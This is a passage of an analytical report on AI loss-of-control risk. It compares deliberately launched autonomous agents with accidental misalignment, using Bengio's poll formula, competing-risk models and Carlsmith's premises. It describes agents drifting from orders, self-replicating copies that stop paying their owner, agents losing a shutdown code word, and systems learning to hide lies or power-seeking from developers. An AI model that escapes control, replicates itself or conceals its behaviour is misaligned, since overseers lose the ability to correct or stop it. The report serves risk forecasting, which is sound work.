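Suppose a man launches an agent with orders to earn money online, pay for its own computing, copy itself when it can afford to, and send half of what remains to his wallet. He keeps no way to change the orders or stop the agent. For the agent to keep his share, something has to remove or override the order to pay him. The table lists the ways this could happen.

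| What changes | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| A summary of the agent's history leaves out the order to pay | Chen saw summaries drop prohibitions, but didn't test orders to pay |
| The agent starts to treat growth as the goal and never hands over its savings | Arike and colleagues and Menon and colleagues saw agents fail to sell their old shares when it was time to return to the original goal |
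| Somebody persuades the agent that paying is wrong | Saebo and colleagues saw comments in code persuade agents to break rules |
| The agent learns from its own records that it does better when it doesn't pay | Liu and colleagues saw agents repeat actions that had earned good feedback |
| Copies that don't pay outgrow the ones that do | No known case among launched agents |

The second change seems the most likely for an agent that is working well. In the trading simulations, agents were worse at giving up what they already held than at making the right new purchases. An agent that has saved for a better server could easily go on saving. It wouldn't need to decide to rob its owner, and if he could ask, it might tell him that it was still working for him. (Arike and colleagues found that agents' statements about their goals usually matched their behaviour, so a dishonest answer is less likely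 than one might fear.)

Copies that don't pay the owner can become the majority only if at least one copy first loses the order to pay. If one copy in a thousand lost it, and a copy could double its numbers each month by keeping all its spare income, the copies that kept everything would outnumber the paying ones after two years if the owner took half of the spare income. That would take ten months if he took all of it and about 11 years if he took a tenth, so the more he takes, the sooner he loses his agents. Real agents would probably grow much more slowly. At a tenth of that growth rate, an owner who takes half would have about 12 years.

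In Ånestrand's scenario, some of the money-making agents pay nobody and earn only to make more copies of themselves, though he doesn't say that they ever paid an owner. He expects some other agents to retrain themselves to escape their ethical limits and accidentally develop harmful tendencies. He also expects agents from the other groups to keep joining the destructive one.

### What drift does to the timing

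Drift hardly delays the first rogue AI unless the agent breaks down and stops running. An agent that no longer pursues its launcher's goal, but still pays for its server, is as far beyond control as one that still pursues it.

Drift could considerably delay the harm that launchers intend, especially if launches are rare. If an agent had a 5% chance each month of losing its mission, and the mission took two years, about 29% of such agents would finish it, so one success would take three or four launches on average. That would mean a delay of a few months if someone launched an agent every month, but more than twenty years if launches happened once a decade. Copies would shorten the delay unless they all failed for the same reason, which they might, since they share a model and instructions.

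Better alignment methods would also shorten the time until deliberate release produces a dangerous rogue AI, because a launcher's agent would be more likely to carry out the goal he gave it. If alignment improves faster than people's ability to keep capable models away from launchers, more of the remaining danger will come from agents that do exactly what their launchers told them to do.

While alignment is poor, deliberate release and accidental misalignment partly overlap. The man who launched the money-making agent gave up control on purpose, but he wanted an income. If his agent begins stealing from hospitals to pay for more copies of itself, the harm comes from misalignment. The agent would then belong in both the count of launches and the count of misaligned agents, so adding the two totals would count it twice.

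Drift can also cause someone to lose control of an agent he never meant to let go. A criminal might send out an agent with an order to shut down whenever he posts a certain code word, so that he can recall it. If a summary of the agent's context omits that order and the agent has already moved to machines he can't reach, he has lost control by accident. An investigator who found the agent a year later might be unable to tell whether he had meant to let it go.

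## What deliberate launch does to estimates of loss of control

If investigators can't always tell a launched agent from an escaped one, forecasters will struggle to count them separately, and most don't try. Bengio came closest in his 2023 FAQ, which includes a poll that asks about deliberate and unintended causes separately and a formula that combines the answers into one risk of catastrophe.

### Bengio's poll

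He asked readers to put a probability on each of four statements:

- **A:** Within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company could afford.
- **B:** Someone will intentionally tell such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- **C:** Someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
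- **D:** Even so, people will be able to protect themselves with existing defensive measures.

All four assume that society makes no relevant change to its regulations. The probabilities of B and C assume that A is true, and the probability of D assumes A and at least one of B and C. The risk of catastrophe is then

PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The product (1 − PB)(1 − PC) is the chance that nobody gives either kind of instruction, so one minus that product is the chance that somebody gives at least one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that PA is 0.8, PB is 0.5, PC is 0.6 and PD is 0.9. The table shows the resulting risk and how it changes when PB or PC falls.

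| Case | PB | PC | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6.4% |
| Nobody orders a catastrophe | 0 | 0.6 | 4.8% |
| Better alignment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.4% |
| Both improvements | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

Catastrophic orders alone would pose a 4% risk. They add only 1.6 percentage points to the total because, in 60% of the futures where somebody gives such an order, somebody also creates a dangerously misaligned AI.

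Better alignment cuts PC to a sixth of its value but lowers the total risk by less than a third, because the catastrophic orders remain. Preventing those orders lowers the total risk by 1.6 points if alignment is poor and by 3.6 points if it is good.

Bengio recommends that people who are unsure of the four probabilities calculate the risk for each plausible set of values and then average the results. Averaging the probabilities first can give a very different answer. Suppose one expert gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 for A to D, and another gives 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.99. The first expert's risk is about 45% and the second's is about 0.1%, so the average risk is 22%. Putting their average probabilities into the formula gives only 13%, because it ignores that the expert who thinks dangerous AIs are more likely also thinks the defences are more likely to fail.

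Statements B and C don't quite correspond to deliberate launch and accident. Someone who orders a catastrophe but can still switch the AI off makes B true, although this is ordinary misuse. Someone who frees an AI out of sympathy and expects no harm doesn't make B true. If he gives it a strong goal of preserving itself, he makes C true, just as a careless company would by doing the same by mistake. An agent that somebody launches to earn money but drifts into stealing also fits better under C. Setting PB to zero therefore removes some misuse and leaves some launches in, so the 1.6 points are only a rough guide to what launches add.

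The poll also starts from a world in which superhuman AI is already cheap, so it leaves out accidents during the access lag. The formula therefore probably overstates the share of the risk that comes from deliberate orders.

### Separate defences for each route

PD has the same value for every kind of attack, whether it involves one dangerous AI or a hundred, and whether defenders have had the model for months or nobody outside a laboratory has seen it. This is a serious weakness, because defenders will usually have a head start against a deliberately launched agent but may have none against one that escapes from a laboratory.

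A simple repair is to give each route its own defences. Let DB be the chance that defences hold against AIs with catastrophic orders, and DC the chance that they hold against misaligned ones. If the two succeed or fail independently, the risk is

PA × (1 − (1 − PB(1 − DB)) × (1 − PC(1 − DC)))

The table keeps the starting values for A, B and C. Without any catastrophic orders, the risk would be 4.8% in every row.

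| Defences against deliberate orders | Defences against misaligned AIs | Risk | Added by deliberate orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, shared | 0.9, shared | 6.4% | 1.6 points |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.6% | 3.8 points |
| 0.98 | 0.9 | 5.6% | 0.8 points |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 16.1% | 11.3 points |

The risk rises from 6.4% to 8.6% even though each defence is as good as before. Where both kinds of AI appear, society has to survive two separate attacks, and its chance of failing at least once is 19% rather than 10%. Neither assumption is quite right, since the same repaired software and the same police would face both attacks, so the risk with defences of 0.9 probably lies between 6.4% and 8.6%.

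With a defence of 0.98 against deliberate orders, the deliberate route adds less than a point. That seems a reasonable guess if launchers have only old models and hacking is their main weapon. The last row might apply if launchers turned to biology, where a head start helps defenders less, or if an insider launched a model that defenders had never seen.

The formula also leaves out how many people launch an agent. If defences had a 98% chance of stopping each launch, at least one of 20 independent launches would still get through 33% of the time, and the total risk would be 17%, not 5.6%. Launches wouldn't be independent, because many launchers would use the same open-weight model, and a defence that stopped one copy would probably stop most of the others. But Bengio points out that existing cyber defences are designed for attacks by single, carefully written pieces of code, not for many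 different pieces of code that AIs launch at once. So a forecaster should estimate how likely the defences are to stop all the launches.

### Causes that the routes share

The formula assumes that B and C are independent, but they probably aren't. If a million people can run a superhuman AI, they will include more would-be murderers and more careless owners, so B and C will tend to be true in the same futures. Suppose two kinds of future are equally likely. In one, PB is 0.9 and PC is 0.95. In the other, they are 0.1 and 0.25. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.6, but the risk with a single PD of 0.9 falls to 5.3%, and deliberate orders add only half a percentage point, because they mostly happen in futures where somebody has already created a misaligned AI.

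PB and PC could also move in opposite directions. If alignment were easy, PC would be low, but people might be more willing to give terrible orders to an AI they expected to obey. Suppose that PB is 0.8 and PC is 0.2 in half of the futures, and that PB is 0.2 and PC is 1 in the other half. The averages are the same again, but the risk is 7.4% and deliberate orders add 2.6 points. So with the same average probabilities, the amount of risk the deliberate route adds can differ by a factor of five, depending on what the two routes have in common.

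Alignment also affects the defences. Bengio agrees that AI could help to fight rogue AIs, but says this would probably need "safe and aligned AI in the first place". If so, the futures with the most misaligned AIs also have the weakest defences. Suppose PC is 0.9 and PD is 0.82 in half of the futures, PC is 0.3 and PD is 0.98 in the other half, and PB is 0.5 in both. The risk is then 7.4% with deliberate orders and 6.7% without them. The total is higher than the original 6.4%, but deliberate orders add less to it, because most of the risk now comes from futures in which accidental misalignment would probably have been enough.

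### Bringing a catastrophe forward

Launches may also bring forward a catastrophe that would have happened anyway. Statisticians use the term "competing risks" for causes that can pre-empt one another. If a man has two fatal illnesses, for example, curing the one that would have killed him first may add only months to his life.

Suppose that accidents lead to a permanent loss of control at a constant rate of *a* a year, and that launches do so at a rate of *d*. Within *T* years, the launches add

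e^(−*aT*) × (1 − e^(−*dT*))

to the total probability. This is the chance that no accident would have caused the loss of control by then, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have. The table assumes that the two rates are equal and looks 50 years ahead.

| Yearly rate of each route | Accidents only | Accidents and launches | Added by launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 4.6 points |
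| 1% | 39.3% | 63.2% | 23.9 points |
| 5% | 91.8% | 99.3% | 7.5 points |
| 20% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | almost nothing |

In every row, a launch is as likely as an accident to come first. The odds of which comes first are therefore a very poor guide to how much launches add to the risk. Launches nearly double the risk where accidents are rare, but mainly bring the date forward where accidents are almost certain. In the third row, they cut the average wait from 20 years to 10.

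Ten years may matter a great deal, though, because the danger might not last. If better alignment and security made loss of control practically impossible after the first decade, the 5% rates would give a 39% risk from accidents alone and 63% with launches. Someone who thinks the danger is temporary should therefore worry more about launches than someone who thinks an accident is inevitable.

Deliberate release and accidental misalignment can preempt each other only when the outcome can happen just once, as with a permanent loss of control. Weak rogue agents can appear more than once. A weak agent can steal money for years without changing the likelihood of a laboratory accident, or it might make an accident less likely by frightening people into taking precautions.

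### Whether a failed launch would be a warning

People don't have to judge their own agents well to launch them, and the worst judges may act first. Suppose 100 people each start planning a catastrophic launch that takes ten years to prepare. Their estimates of the preparation time average ten years, with a standard deviation of two years, and each person launches when they think they are ready. The person who underestimates the task most launches first, after about five years on average. That launch would probably fail, and governments would then have another five years to protect themselves against the competent planners.

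The argument is weaker if there are few launchers. With only three, the first would launch after about eight years, when that person might be nearly ready. People might also laugh at a hopeless attack instead of tightening access to AI. Nobody seems to have tightened access because of ChaosGPT, an agent that someone told to destroy humanity in 2023.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discusses a similar argument about misaligned systems. He uses "warning shots" to mean cases where people notice and stop fairly weak AIs' attempts to seek power in ways their designers didn't intend. He thinks such warnings should make us very worried, and that earlier ones are better because weak systems are easier to control and researchers have more time to respond. But he doubts they would be enough.

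Developers may notice a problem and still fail to solve it, and some solutions only hide it. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies its developers would detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts to seek power would fail, so these warning signs may stop even though the systems are no safer. And some people will go ahead despite the warnings, for profit or national advantage. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions were still a growing problem when he was writing.

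His point about capable systems keeping quiet applies less to launches. A misaligned agent that can plan has a reason to wait until it can win, but an overconfident person launching an AI doesn't wait, so foolish launches could still provide warnings after misaligned agents had learned to hide. A failed launch would show that somebody was willing to release an AI, and perhaps that hosting companies didn't check their customers, but laboratories would learn little from it about whether their own models were misaligned. Governments might respond by restricting access, which would also reduce the number of careless owners, but they couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded.

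Although the incidents of 2026 were accidents, they are some evidence of how people react. OpenAI closed the holes its agents had used, and Anthropic's chief executive argued for slower development. But open-weight developers kept publishing stronger models after the July attack, so the incidents don't seem to have made it harder for a launcher to get a capable model.

People also disagreed about what the warning meant. Melanie Mitchell thought the agents had hacked because people told them to, while Marius Hobbhahn thought companies were failing to fix a problem they badly wanted to fix. After a failed launch, it would be even easier to blame one bad person and carry on as before. Alarmed people can also get the cause wrong. The US Homeland Security Secretary repeated a theory that superintelligence had caused November's outages, but investigators traced them to ordinary faults.

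If defences against deliberate orders are 0.98, the total risk is 5.6%, compared with 4.8% if nobody ever launched anything. If a failed launch scared people enough to halve the later risk from accidents, the total would drop to 4.4%. The scare would have to cut the accident risk by about a third to bring the total back to 4.8%. If failed launches instead made people complacent and raised the accident risk by a quarter, the total would be 6.1%.

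Launching a weak agent on purpose, as a public service, would still be a terrible idea. The benefit depends entirely on a reaction that the launcher can't control, and an agent that is harmless today could download a better model next year.

### What the published estimates count

Whether a published estimate includes deliberate launches depends on its definition of loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This definition covers both deliberate release and accidental misalignment because it doesn't specify how the systems came to be outside control. But the *International AI Safety Report* puts loss of control in its chapter on malfunctions, separate from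 malicious use, and a deliberately launched agent may not have malfunctioned.

Other definitions are narrower. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that people who discuss loss of control usually mean a takeover by AIs that are both capable and misaligned. One definition it quotes requires "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". If a launcher wants mass death and his agent causes it, the consequences are intended, at least by him.

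Uuk and colleagues describe a scheme from 2025 that grades cases by severity and persistence, meaning how many people they affect and how hard it is to interrupt the consequences. It has three degrees:

- deviation, with low severity and low persistence
- bounded loss of control, with high severity and low persistence
- strict loss of control, with high severity and high persistence

A weak launched agent that hides on rented servers would have low severity and high persistence, the one combination missing from the list. Such an agent may be the most likely first result of a deliberate launch. A forecaster using the scheme might leave it out, or might greatly overstate it by counting it as a strict loss of control.

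*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that loss-of-control scenarios range from accidental to intentional. It recommends that assessors track what AI systems can do to undermine control, and how often and why they do it. Capability tests are useful for assessing both accidental and deliberate loss of control. Tests of how often a model misbehaves are much less useful for forecasting deliberate launches, because that forecast depends on how often people would tell a model to escape control, which no test of the model can measure.

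The reports give less information about probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tells policymakers to prepare for loss of control, though its likelihood, nature and timing are all uncertain. In February 2026 it judged that AI systems at the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Neither statement distinguishes deliberate release from accidental misalignment.

Carlsmith estimated the probability that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He loosely defines such a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column of the table, added for this report, shows whether a catastrophe caused by a deliberate launch would need the same premise.

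| Premise | Probability | Would a launch need it? |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI agents that plan and understand power | 65% | Yes |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Partly, since somebody must build the model |
| Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive | 40% | No |
| Some of the agents in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | The damage, but the power-seeking could be intended |
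| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | Yes |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Yes |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%, but he is not confident in that figure. Higher and lower probabilities gave him a range from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

His estimate excludes the clearest cases of deliberate launch. He counts only power-seeking that an AI's designers didn't intend and that comes from problems with its objectives. He calls an AI that cares only about making paper clips fully aligned with its builder if the builder has the same goal, however much harm the AI does. An agent that spreads because its maker told it to is aligned in the same sense. He also says he leaves out scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

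But a deliberate launch would fit his description if, for example, activists freed a company's model and it then sought power in ways the company never intended. He also treats a case as unintended if the designers thought their system would probably seek power, didn't want it to, and deployed it anyway. He admits that this classification "isn't particularly principled". He would add a point or two to his estimate for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises, such as systems people build out of scientific curiosity.

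If people can build such agents at all, his premises imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe through misalignment. To double his overall estimate, the excluded launches would then need about a 9% chance of causing one independently. If his last two premises are right and apply equally to launches, that would require about a 23% chance that launched agents do more than $1 trillion of damage. With a 5% chance of that much damage, his estimate would rise only from 5.1% to about 6.3%.

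Surveys are harder to adjust, because respondents don't say which causes they included. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The wording covers accidents, launches, war and any other cause that involves AI. Adding an allowance for launches to the 5% would correct for researchers who had only misalignment in mind, but it would count launches twice for those who had already included them.

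A later poll did ask about causes, but it surveyed language models instead of people. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that researchers put the same question to 241 models from 33 developers, then asked each to choose the most likely cause from four categories. Almost all chose loss of control over AI, which the researchers also labelled "rogue AI". That label could cover both an agent that escaped and one that somebody released, so the answers don't separate the routes either. The models' agreement is also weak evidence about which cause is most likely, because models learn from what people have written, and most writing about rogue AI concerns misalignment.

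The choice of people to ask can change the estimate far more than any allowance for deliberate launches. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at an event at Harvard University answered a version of the 2023 question before the event began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. Some of the difference is probably because the audience had chosen to attend and the organisers had added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI to the question.
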